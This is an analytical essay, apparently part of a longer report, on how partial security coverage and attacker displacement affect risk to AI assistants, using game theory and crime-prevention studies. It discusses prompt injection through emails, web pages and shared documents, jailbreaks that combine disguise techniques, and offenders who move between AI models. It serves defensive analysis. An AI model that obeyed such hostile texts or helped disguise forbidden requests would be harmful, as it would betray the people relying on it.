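The figure of 1,000 users per attacker is less reassuring for a company whose assistant holds valuable secrets, since a patient attacker has good reason to target it. The figure also counts people rather than attacks, and an attacker who uses a language model to write and revise hostile texts can pursue many targets at once. A shortage of patient criminals may therefore protect ordinary users less than it did in the past.

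## The view that coverage works by changing what attackers gain

Researchers who study the economics of security treat an attacker as someone who weighs the gain from an attack against what it would take to carry out. They don't assume that attackers will carry on as before, as in the proportional view, or that they will always find the gap, as in the rival view. A control matters only as far as it changes the attacker's comparison, so the same coverage can remove none of the risk, a proportional share of it, or all of it.

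### When an attack is worth the effort

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the condition for attackers who want money. Their average gain *G*, counting the attacks that fail, has to exceed their cost *C*:

E[G] − C > 0

The cost of an attack includes finding victims and turning access into cash, which is often the hard part. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't recall. A mule can be used only once or twice, and the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of passwords does. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". If attacks cost nothing, or the prize had no limit, the condition would stop nobody and the defender would have to block every attack.

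A filter that stops nine hostile emails in ten cuts the sender's average gain, before costs, by 90%. Whether this changes what the sender does depends on the cost of an attack, the value of a success and the alternatives. Suppose that each of the 60 hostile emails to the company's assistant comes from a different sender and costs $2 to write. A success is worth $10 to 40 of the senders and $100 to the other 20. With the filter running, an email brings the first 40 senders $1 on average, less than it costs, so they stop. The other 20 still make an average profit of $8 per email, but they might do better with a hostile web page, which nothing blocks. They switch if a page costs them $20 but stay with email if it costs $200.

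| Cost of a hostile web page | Loss by email | Loss by web page | Loss by document | Total | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 40% |
| $200 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 42 | 58% |

The proportional estimate for this filter was 54%. The true figure can be higher or lower, and here the difference is due entirely to the resources attackers need to use a route the filter doesn't cover.

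Coverage can protect people who don't have it. Suppose an attack costs $10 per target and an unprotected target yields $15 on average. Half of the targets then install a control that stops the attack. If the attacker can't tell which half, the average yield drops to $7.50 and the attack no longer pays against anyone. If the protected targets are easy to recognise, the attacker skips them and the other half gains nothing. Herley shows that telling targets apart can be hard. When one target in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among the rest.

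Field evidence indicates that cost holds attackers back. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predict that, because building a working attack on a software flaw has a large fixed cost, mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer easy flaws and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of about two million attacks matched these predictions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an everyday example. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

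### Two targets and one guard

Game theorists have a standard model, the Stackelberg security game, for a defender who can't guard everything. The defender moves first by choosing how likely each target is to have a guard. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines the game by four payoffs for each target, one for each side if the attack meets a guard and one for each side if it doesn't. A guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's loss need not equal the other's gain.

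Take two targets worth 100 each to both sides, and one guard who stops any attack on the target where he stands. The attacker makes a single attempt. For a target with coverage probability *c*, the attacker expects to gain

(1 − c) × 100 − cost of an attempt

| Guard | Cost of an attempt | Attacker's best expected gain | Expected loss | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the same target | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0% |
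| At either target at random | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50% |
| Always at the same target | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0% |
| At either target at random | 60 | −10, so no attack | 0 | 100% |

The guard covers half of the targets in every row. When the guard is fixed, the attacker chooses the unguarded target, so the guard prevents no loss. A random guard prevents half of the loss when attempts are cheap. When an attempt costs more than 50, random guarding makes the expected gain smaller than the cost, so the attacker doesn't attack and the defender loses nothing.

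With ten targets worth 100 each and attempts that cost 25, each randomly placed guard reduces the expected loss by 10 until there are seven, when the attacker still expects a profit of 5. An eighth guard would reduce the expected gain from an attempt to 20, which is less than its cost, so the attacker would give up and the loss would fall from 30 to zero. Fixed guards at nine of the ten targets would achieve nothing, because the attacker would go to the tenth. In general, the attacker gives up once coverage exceeds 1 − (cost ÷ value), so a defender facing cheap attacks on valuable targets needs nearly complete coverage to deter them.

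A defender who can guard only one of two targets can choose at random but favor the more valuable one. Suppose the first target is worth 100 and the second 50. If the defender tosses a coin, the expected loss is 50, because the attacker goes for the first target. Guarding the first target two-thirds of the time makes both equally attractive to the attacker and reduces the expected loss to about 33.

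Punishment lowers the coverage that a defender needs. If the guard can impose a penalty of 100 on anyone he catches, the coin toss deters even an attacker whose attempts cost 20, since an even chance of winning or losing 100 isn't worth paying 20 for. A burglar caught by a guard goes to prison, but most software filters impose little penalty. Someone whose hostile email is blocked has usually lost only the time it took to write.

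### Random patrols at an airport

The best-known use of these games is at Los Angeles International Airport. Police couldn't watch every road and terminal. They used to alternate checkpoints, so one open today would be closed tomorrow, and anyone who watched for a few days could learn the pattern. In August 2007 the police began using a program called ARMOR to choose checkpoints at random, and that November they extended it to dog patrols.

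*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes how the program weights its choices. If the police can put checkpoints on two of three roads, and two of the roads lead to much more valuable targets than the third, the program might pick those two roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. It also allows for several types of attacker with different aims and means, each of whom may attack one target or stay away.

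In the model, one of two types of attacker stayed away once there were two checkpoints. Three dog teams with weighted assignments also did better than six teams with every assignment equally likely. On a typical Friday, the police scored 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. These scores depend on payoffs that the designers put into the model, so they show what good weighting can do only if the payoffs are right. The evidence from the airport is thinner. Police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people trying to drive in with weapons, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. Arrest counts also don't measure how many people decided not to come.

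Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that AI companies should use the same method. One of their proposals is for checking the ratings that paid workers give a model's answers during training. Corrupting 1–5% of these ratings can noticeably change how a model behaves, and no company can recheck them all. If a company always rechecks the same kinds of sample, a dishonest rater can learn which ones are safe to corrupt. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend random audits, weighted towards the ratings that would do most damage if corrupted. They propose a similar method for dividing reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release.

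The audit proposal fits the model well, because a rater has something to lose and can watch what the company does. The case for treating pre-release reviews as a game is weaker. Kim and colleagues use "attacker" to mean ordinary failures as well as malicious people, but ordinary failures don't seek out gaps. Reviewers who planned against an imaginary opponent would therefore look in the wrong places.

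A single random check can both catch honest errors and deter cheats. In Srivastava's refund example, reviews stopped 31% of unsafe refunds. A cheat who wants $200 still expects to make about $138, so the reviews alone wouldn't discourage anyone. But if the company closes the accounts of people it catches, the reviews deter every cheat who values their account at more than about $445.

### Attackers who choose imperfectly

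So far the attacker has always picked the best target. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced a softer assumption, that people choose better options more often, though not always. In the version that security researchers use, an attacker picks option *i*, with expected gain *Uᵢ*, with probability

qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) ÷ Σₖ e^(λUₖ)

The number λ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in gain. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and when λ is large the attacker almost always picks the option with the largest gain.

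In the earlier example with the fixed guard and attempts that cost 20, the attacker expects to lose 20 at the guarded target and to gain 80 at the other. Without a guard, the loss would be 100.

| Sensitivity λ | Chance of choosing the unguarded target | Expected loss | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 73 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 99 | 1% |

The top row is the proportional view, and the bottom row is almost exactly the view that attackers use whatever is left open. In this model, the two views are different estimates of how well attackers can tell a guarded target from an open one. A defender could in principle decide between them by measuring this.

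Attackers who choose imperfectly make a fixed guard more effective, but they are harder to deter. When each attempt costs 60, the random guard deters a perfectly rational attacker. With staying at home as a third option, an attacker with λ = 0.05 still attacks 55% of the time, despite losing 10 on average, so the guard removes 71% of the risk instead of all of it.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) measured λ by experiment in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. People recruited online chose one of eight gates to open, three of which were guarded. The screen showed each gate's chance of having a guard, the reward for opening it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. At least 80 people played each version of the game, earning a cent per point.

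About two-thirds of the time, players chose a different gate from the one a perfectly rational attacker would have picked. Guard assignments that allowed for imperfect choices did better than those designed for a perfect attacker in six of seven sets of payoffs, by statistically significant margins. Much of the advantage came from gates that looked too unattractive to need a guard. One offered a reward of 1 against a penalty of 10, and some strategies guarded it at most 5% of the time, but about 10% of players chose it. A defender could make the same mistake by assuming that no sensible attacker would target some part of a system.

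Yang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.55 from one group of players and 0.76 from earlier data, in a game with rewards of up to 10. The payoffs in the two-target example are ten times larger, so the equivalent values are roughly 0.055 and 0.076, and players like these would choose the unguarded target more than 99% of the time. They did worse with the eight gates because several of them offered similar returns. People are therefore quite good at spotting one obvious gap but poor at ranking many similar ones, at least when they are shown the odds, which real attackers have to discover for themselves.

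*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that the general form of this model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type, so a good fit alone is no evidence for it. The one-parameter formula is stricter, and Yang and colleagues tested it on different people from those whose data produced the estimate of 0.55. But anyone who picks λ after seeing the attacks can make the formula match almost any level of risk between the two extremes.

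### When deterrence is worth its price

A defender may be able to deter an attacker and still be better off not doing so. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) use an investment game to work out when this is true. The defender of an AI system invests in finding flaws before attackers do and in repairing the system quickly after a break-in. The attacker sees these investments and decides how hard to search for a flaw. Majumdar and Chavan also prove when continued repair eventually covers a finite set of attacks.

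Let the defender find flaws at rate *m* and repair break-ins at rate *μ*, so that a break-in lasts 1/*μ* on average. The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time that access lasts. Each unit of search effort costs *a* and finds flaws at rate *r*. The first small amount of effort raises the chance of winning the race by *r*/*m* per unit, and winning is worth *v*/*μ*. If the product of the two is no more than *a*, searching never pays, so the attacker gives up when

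m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ a

In the paper's main example, *m*, *μ*, *r* and *a* all equal 1 and *v* equals 4. The left side is 1 and the right side is 4, so the attacker searches and gets in half of the time. The defender loses 8 for each unit of time under attack.

| Finding rate *m* | Repair rate *μ* | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 4.0 | |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 2.3 | 41% |
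| 1 | 2 | 29% | 1.2 | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Faster repair reduces break-ins even though it doesn't directly keep attackers out, because access that ends sooner is worth less effort to them. It also shortens the break-ins that still happen. The economic view is most distinctive here, because counting only blocked attacks would miss these benefits.

If raising the finding rate by one unit costs 1.5 and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2, the cheapest way to deter the attacker costs 3.43. If the defender instead spends 1.40, mostly on repair, the attacker still gets in a third of the time and the expected loss is 1.63, for a total of 3.03. The defender therefore does better to accept some attacks. In this example, full deterrence is best only if a unit of finding costs at most 1 or a unit of repair costs at most 0.25. The price limit for finding is proportional to the attacker's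 cost, so it halves if attacking becomes half as expensive.

Majumdar and Chavan also model a case where the attacker's costs are an eighth of the original and defences are cheaper. The defender's best plan is then to spend only on repair. The attacker succeeds 73% of the time, but the expected time under attack is 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 if the defender can invest only in finding flaws.

In the model, a control can reduce break-ins even as attacks increase. When the attacker's cost is 0.25 and the defender quadruples the finding rate from 1 to 4, the attacker searches a third harder, but break-ins fall from 75% to 50%. A company that counted only attacks would conclude that its investment had provoked more of them and achieved nothing.

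Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative and don't take them from real attacks. Their model also has only one attacker, who can search the defended system or do nothing, so it leaves out attackers who move to another victim. It still shows that the best level of protection can be well below the level needed to deter the attacker, even when the defender knows exactly what the attacker will do.

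### More combinations than a defender can cover

Coverage does not deter attackers who lose nothing by trying. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models people who disguise a forbidden request to a language model by combining several techniques. The defender divides a fixed budget *B* among pairs of a goal and a combination of techniques. One unit blocks a pair completely, and a fraction of a unit blocks it that fraction of the time. The attacker knows which combination the defense is weakest against for a given goal and uses that one.

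If work on one combination gives no protection against another, the defender does best to concentrate on the commonest goal and spread the budget evenly over every combination. With *N* combinations, and a share *p* of attackers pursuing the commonest goal, the attack success rate is

1 − (B ÷ N) × p

Suppose there are ten techniques, a budget of nine units and only one goal.

| Techniques combined | Combinations | Attacks blocked |
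|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 45 | 20% |
| 3 | 120 | 7.5% |

Doubling the budget would still double the share of attacks blocked, until everything is covered. But each unit of budget blocks a smaller share as attackers learn to combine more techniques, and the number of combinations grows much faster than any budget is likely to. If attackers had five equally common goals instead of one, every figure in the last column would be a fifth as large.

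This is a worst case, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that learns to catch one disguise will usually catch some similar ones, and their general model allows for this. They also note that elaborate disguises can make the answers less useful to the attacker, which the simple version ignores. Most importantly for the economic view, the simple version assumes that attacks take no money, time or effort. It therefore can't show whether blocking 20% of attempts would lead any attackers to stop, and its pessimistic result comes partly from its assumptions.

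The proposed remedy is to deceive attackers. If the defender can make one combination look weak by accepting the request and returning a harmless answer, attackers will concentrate on that combination and the defender can put the budget there. One unit per goal is then enough, so in the example a budget of nine would block everything. This reverses the usual assumption of a Stackelberg game, that the attacker sees the defences correctly, and it works only while attackers stay fooled. An attacker who can check the answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote, will soon try other combinations.

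### Unknown costs and attackers who don't count them

All of these results depend on what an attack is worth to the attacker, which defenders seldom know. Korzhyk and colleagues make this point about security games in general, and Kim and colleagues list it among the main obstacles to using them for AI. The uncertainty matters most near the point where attackers give up. With two targets and a randomly placed guard, a defender who thinks an attempt costs the attacker 60 will expect no losses. If the true cost is 45, the attacker will attack and the expected loss is 50.

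Even then the random guard has saved half, so the defender can be fairly confident of the proportional share and treat anything more as a bonus. This holds even if attackers don't study the defences. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of these games, the best plan against an attacker who watches first is also a sound plan against one who doesn't. Deterrence, however, works only if attackers know their odds are bad. A filter that silently discards hostile emails won't discourage the senders until they notice that nothing is getting through.

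The result also requires that the attacker choose one target, and Korzhyk and colleagues show that it can fail when an attacker hits several. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, because an attacker can put the same hostile text in an email, a web page and a shared document at once. Suppose the attacker in the two-target example can try both, at 20 per attempt. Moving the guard at random then doesn't help. If the targets hold separate prizes, he saves half of the total whether he moves or not, because the attacker tries both targets either way. If both lead to the same secret, he saves nothing, because the other attempt gets through.

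Attack costs are also falling. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, less the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. This is why criminals have mostly ignored programs with few users. Suppose a program has 1,000 users, each worth $20 to an attacker, and finding a usable flaw takes $50,000 of skilled work. The attack loses $30,000. If a language model does the same work for $5,000, the attack makes a profit of $15,000. The model needn't be reliable, since an attack that fails one time in ten loses only a tenth of its revenue. Companies that have relied on being too small to attack are likely to lose that protection first, and they may not notice, because their own systems won't have changed.

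Some people have reasons to attack that no filter will remove. Carlini and colleagues mention curiosity, ideology, the wish to disrupt a service, the theft of trade secrets and national security. Pita and colleagues allowed for attackers at the airport who would gain from the publicity even if the police caught them. A control can still stop some attempts by such attackers, but it won't make them give up.

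How much undeterred attackers matter depends on the damage they do. Suppose ten attackers face the random guard. Nine want money, and each would cause a loss of 100, but an attempt costs them 60, so they stay away. The tenth is a spy who will attack regardless. If the spy would also cause a loss of 100, the guard cuts the total expected loss from 1,000 to 50, or by 95%. If the spy would cause a loss of 10,000, the total falls from 10,900 to 5,000, or by 54%, which is only slightly more than the share of targets the guard covers.

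## Whether attackers move to what is not covered

The email filter on the company's assistant stops 54 hostile texts a month, and the three views disagree about what the senders do next. Criminologists have argued for decades over the same problem, which they call displacement: blocked attackers move to targets, times or methods that a control doesn't cover. If a lock only sends a burglar to the house next door, it does little to reduce burglary on the street.

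### The displacement rate

Let the displacement rate *d* be the share of blocked attacks that attackers redirect to something uncovered. Let *k* be the average loss from a redirected attack, divided by the loss that a blocked one would have caused. The proportional formula then becomes

share of risk removed = coverage × block rate × (1 − d × k)

For the assistant, a redirected text does as much harm as the blocked one would have, so *k* is 1, and a displacement rate *d* of 50% halves the saving from 54 units to 27. The proportional view assumes that *d* is 0, while the rival view assumes that it is close to 1.

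The value of *k* matters as much as the rate at which blocked senders move. Suppose again that the company keeps its payroll in the shared documents, so an attack there does 20 units of harm. If one blocked sender in twenty moves to documents, the extra harm equals the harm the filter prevents. If more move, the company would have been better off without the filter.

The displacement rate can also be negative. When attackers can't tell which targets a control covers, they may leave some uncovered targets alone too. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

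Measuring *d* is much harder than measuring a block rate. A company can count the emails its filter stops, but the redirected attacks may hit another company. Someone has to find where those attacks went and estimate how many attacks would have happened there anyway.

### One car tracker, sold in two ways

The clearest evidence on hidden coverage comes from Lojack, a radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car and can't be detected from the outside. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that as the device spread through American cities, car theft fell sharply in city centres and more modestly in the rest of each state, while other crimes hardly changed. NBER's summary of the research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles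 after Lojack arrived. Those are raw declines, so they include the effects of whatever else changed in each city.

*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) puts the share of cars with the device in Ayres and Levitt's analysis at only 1.5% to 2%. Under the proportional formula, that coverage would reduce theft by at most 2%. Because thieves had to treat every car as possibly protected, owners who bought the device received less than a tenth of its total benefit, and other car owners in the area received the rest.

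Gonzalez-Navarro's model helps to explain how such low coverage could reduce theft so much. Thieves sell to workshops that break up or resell stolen cars, and any car with a transmitter may lead the police to the workshop. If 2% of cars have one, a workshop that takes in 100 stolen cars has an 87% chance of receiving at least one. Low, hidden coverage works well against someone who repeats the crime many times and can't risk a single failure.

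Lojack had a very different effect in Mexico. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install it free of charge in new cars of certain models in certain states, and its dealers ran large publicity campaigns naming the models. Thefts of those cars fell by about 55%. But Gonzalez-Navarro found that thefts in neighbouring states rose enough to offset most of this reduction, with the largest increases among the same models that came with Lojack in the participating states. Thefts did not change significantly in more distant states, or among unprotected cars within the participating states, so a study that looked for displacement only within the participating states would have missed it.

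Owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service after the first year, and only 40% of three-year-old cars in the programme still had it. Theft of three-year-old cars nevertheless fell by about as much as theft of new cars, all of which had the service. Thieves were evidently avoiding the whole model because they couldn't tell which cars were covered.

The two countries differ in their police and their markets for stolen cars, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of visibility. The results do fit the theory of random coverage, because American thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected, while Mexican thieves could find out from advertisements.

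### A device that thieves could guess at

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its key. Thieves cannot see it from the street but can often guess which cars have it. The European Union required one in all new cars from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses this sudden change to measure the device's effect, comparing theft rates for 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and allowing for each car's age, model and year of manufacture. Different models got the device in different years, which made it possible to separate its effect from the general trend in theft.

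Cars with the immobiliser had a 72% lower risk of theft. The risk for older cars without it rose by 26%, though that estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtract the increase from the reduction to get a net reduction of 46%, and conclude that a little less than a third of the avoided thefts shifted to older cars.

The subtraction is only a rough guide to total thefts, because the two percentages apply to different groups of cars. Suppose half of all cars have the device and each half would otherwise suffer 100 thefts. Thefts fall to 28 in the protected half and rise to 126 in the other half. The displacement rate is 36%, and total thefts fall by 23%, compared with the 36% that the proportional formula predicts.

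Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is, and the model sometimes does too. The Peugeot 205, for example, never had an engine immobiliser as standard, and Peugeot replaced it with the 206 in 1998. Cars built just before immobilisers became standard had lower theft rates than older ones, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected cars. Van Ours and Vollaard lacked the earlier data needed to confirm this. They also checked whether thieves had switched to motorcycles, but motorcycle theft fell throughout the period.

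This kind of displacement shrinks as coverage grows, because old cars are scrapped and thieves run out of unprotected ones to steal. An AI company that protects one product but leaves another unprotected for years can't expect the same decline.

### What the reviews of crime prevention count

Reviews of many types of crime, not just car theft, also find that displacement is far from automatic. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, gathered 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular situation. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and signs of the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Where crime did move, the resulting increase was on average smaller than the original reduction.

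That 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, however small, so it would be a mistake to use it as *d* in the formula. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the data were "consistent with" displacement, that many of the studies had weak designs, and that most gave no way to compare the amount displaced with the amount prevented.

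Police patrols provide a harder test because offenders can see them. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) covers 65 studies of extra policing at the places with the most crime, 27 of them randomised trials. Crime fell at those places by a small but meaningful amount, and neighbouring areas were more likely to see crime fall too than to receive displaced crime. The result in Mexico was different, probably because attackers need to know where coverage ends before they can move to what is not covered. Thieves there knew exactly which of Ford's cars had a tracker, whereas an offender who sees a patrol on one street doesn't know whether the next street has one.

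These reviews are good evidence against assuming that everyone moves to an uncovered target. They are weaker evidence of how many attackers would move when a control covers only part of an AI system, because moving may take much less effort there. A burglar who changes neighbourhood has to travel, learn the new streets and risk getting caught in an unfamiliar place, while someone who has already written a hostile email may only have to paste the text into a web page.

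### Metal detectors and the move to kidnapping

The strongest evidence for near-complete displacement comes from terrorism. Airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors in January 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist William Landes showed in 1978 that hijackings fell steeply in the three years after installation began. Enders later looked at other attacks as well and found that terrorists had replaced hijackings one for one with other complex operations such as kidnappings.

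*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. It modelled the different kinds of attack together to detect whether some increased as others fell. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

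CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises a 2006 review of five studies by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley. On average, tighter airport security led to 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period, a displacement rate of about 109%. The combined effect on terrorism was not statistically significant, which is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they don't independently confirm one another.

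Counting attacks may even overstate how much the detectors helped. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s. In the formula, *k* was greater than 1. Blocking the less harmful method can increase total harm even when the number of attacks stays the same.

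Displacement probably varied among hijackers. A kidnapping can bring the same ransom, release of prisoners or publicity as a hijacking, so it was a good substitute for a group that wanted those things. It was no use to someone who wanted to fly to Cuba and claim asylum, as many hijackers of American flights did around 1980. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, found that even among groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors, some alternative targets, weapons and kinds of attack became more common and others less common.

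### Accounts with a second lock

Online accounts resemble AI systems more closely, because attackers can try many of them from anywhere. When a login looks suspicious, Google may ask for further proof of identity, which it calls a challenge. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined how challenges worked against real attackers in early 2018. Their data included 300,000 challenges to bots that try passwords in bulk, 50,867 to phishers who trick people into giving their passwords away, and 453 to attackers who had singled out particular victims.

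| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the login on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Give the registered backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (± 26 points) |
| Give the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

A control can stop nearly all attackers of one kind but few of another. Asking users where they last logged in stopped every bot in a small sample but only a tenth of phishers, who had probably collected that information along with the password.

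Doerfler and colleagues also recorded how often attackers skipped a challenge to try a different one, which is displacement on a very small scale. Bots skipped none of the phone prompts, while phishers skipped 45% and targeted attackers 43%. This difference suggests that indiscriminate attackers mostly leave when they meet an obstacle, and that attackers who have put some work into a victim look for another way in. However, some of the bots may only have been checking whether passwords worked, and so had no reason to continue.

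Google limited what attackers could gain by looking for an easier login challenge. An account with a registered phone offered only device-based challenges, and failing one didn't unlock an easier one. Google kept out more than 99.99% of bots and 92% of phishers, counted by account rather than by challenge. Google could not see what phishers did on other services. Only about a fifth of 400,000 accounts with stolen passwords had any new login during the study, and Doerfler and colleagues suggest that some phishers may have wanted the passwords for another service.

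A displacement rate is therefore an average over different attackers, and it can be low overall but high among those who cause the most loss. Suppose that 48 of the 60 senders of hostile email are indiscriminate and never switch, while the other 12 always do. Only 20% of the blocked attacks move. But if each of the 12 would cause ten units of loss and each of the 48 only one, the 12 account for 71% of the loss the filter blocks, and all of that loss returns through the web pages and documents. The filter then removes about 21% of the company's total loss.

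With multifactor authentication, users routinely give a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, when they log in. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated its effect on Microsoft's business accounts between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used the confirmed break-ins to estimate the rate across the whole population. Attackers got into 0.0079% of accounts with multifactor authentication and 1.0071% of those without it, so the risk was 99.22% lower with it.

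That figure is a good reason for an individual company to turn the feature on, but it doesn't show how much the feature reduced break-ins overall. The estimates imply that roughly half of the accounts had it, so by the proportional formula it would have removed about half of the total risk. If attackers moved to accounts without it, the true reduction could be much smaller, and the 99% figure would not change.

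To see why, take two equal groups of accounts that would each suffer 100 break-ins, and a control that stops 99 of the 100 in the first group. If nobody moves, the comparison is 1 break-in against 100, and the total falls from 200 to 101. If all 99 blocked attackers move to the second group, the comparison becomes 1 against 199. The control now appears to cut the risk by 99.5%, although the total is still 200. Comparing protected with unprotected targets makes a control look better the more attackers it displaces. (The immobiliser study avoided this problem by comparing older cars before and after the protected ones appeared.)

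Meyer and colleagues also looked at accounts whose passwords had leaked. Multifactor authentication stopped 98.6% of the 7,861 attacks in which someone tried a leaked password on an account that used it. This is a sound block rate, but it does not show where those attackers went next.

A breach at Microsoft shows how one uncovered account can let attackers in. In January 2024 the company discovered that a group which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service had reached its corporate email. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the group got in through an old test account without multifactor authentication. From there it found a forgotten test application with extensive access to the company's main systems. Microsoft's current rules would have required multifactor authentication on such an account,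 but nobody had applied them to this one.

Intruders also broke into Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* reports that they entered through a remote access portal without multifactor authentication, and that UnitedHealth faces more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year.

Neither case proves that the control elsewhere diverted the attackers, because even attackers who tried accounts at random would get in mostly through the unprotected ones. But the cases do show that an unprotected account can be as valuable to an attacker as a protected one if it gives access to the same things. The Russian group got the email it presumably wanted from the start, whereas a car thief who settles for an older car gets less than he wanted.

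### Offenders who use several AI models

When a company that sells access to a language model restricts misuse, the obvious alternative for attackers is another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on accounts the company had banned, notes that offenders increasingly use more than one model. One propaganda operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to work on automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had recently described one of the offenders OpenAI had disrupted in its own threat report.

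OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and may involve different models at different stages of an operation.

These cases show that offenders know about other models and can use them, so switching is easy for at least some. They are weaker evidence of displacement. Enders and Sandler distinguished between attacks that replace each other and attacks that are used together, and an offender could use two models in either way. The propaganda operation may have wanted a video model to make videos, regardless of what ChatGPT would write. To show displacement, OpenAI would need cases in which an offender met a refusal or a ban and then did the same work elsewhere. It would rarely see them, because its records don't show what offenders do after they leave for good.

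An offender can also return some time after a ban. OpenAI had disrupted the Russian operation before, and it came back. Losing an account is a mild penalty compared with the prison sentence a Mexican car thief risked.

Models with downloadable weights raise the same problem in a stronger form. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one, as Moulton and colleagues did with a small version of DeepSeek's model, and the developer can't then screen requests or close an account. Whether such models make the safeguards on commercial ones ineffective depends largely on *k*. Suppose a leading model would give a criminal project a 30% chance of success and an unguarded one would give it 10%. If the leading model's safeguards block every such project and all the criminals move to the unguarded model, displacement is complete, but the safeguards still prevent two-thirds of the loss. If the unguarded model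 improves until it also gives a 30% chance, the same safeguards prevent none of the loss.

Attackers who are blocked from using an AI model can also carry on without AI. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, told Axios that offenders mostly used ChatGPT to improve tactics they already had rather than to invent new ones. Someone who could run a scam before ChatGPT can still run it after a ban. In such cases, blocking access prevents only the losses that the model's help would have added, which may be much less than the scam's total losses.

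### What decides how many move

These results vary partly because switching is harder for some attackers than for others. A hijacker's organisation already had the people and weapons for a kidnapping, while a car thief who could no longer start new cars by hand had to find older ones or learn a new trade. Someone who attacks the assistant with a hostile email can reuse most of it on a web page. Getting a file into the company's shared documents may require an invitation, which will put off more people.

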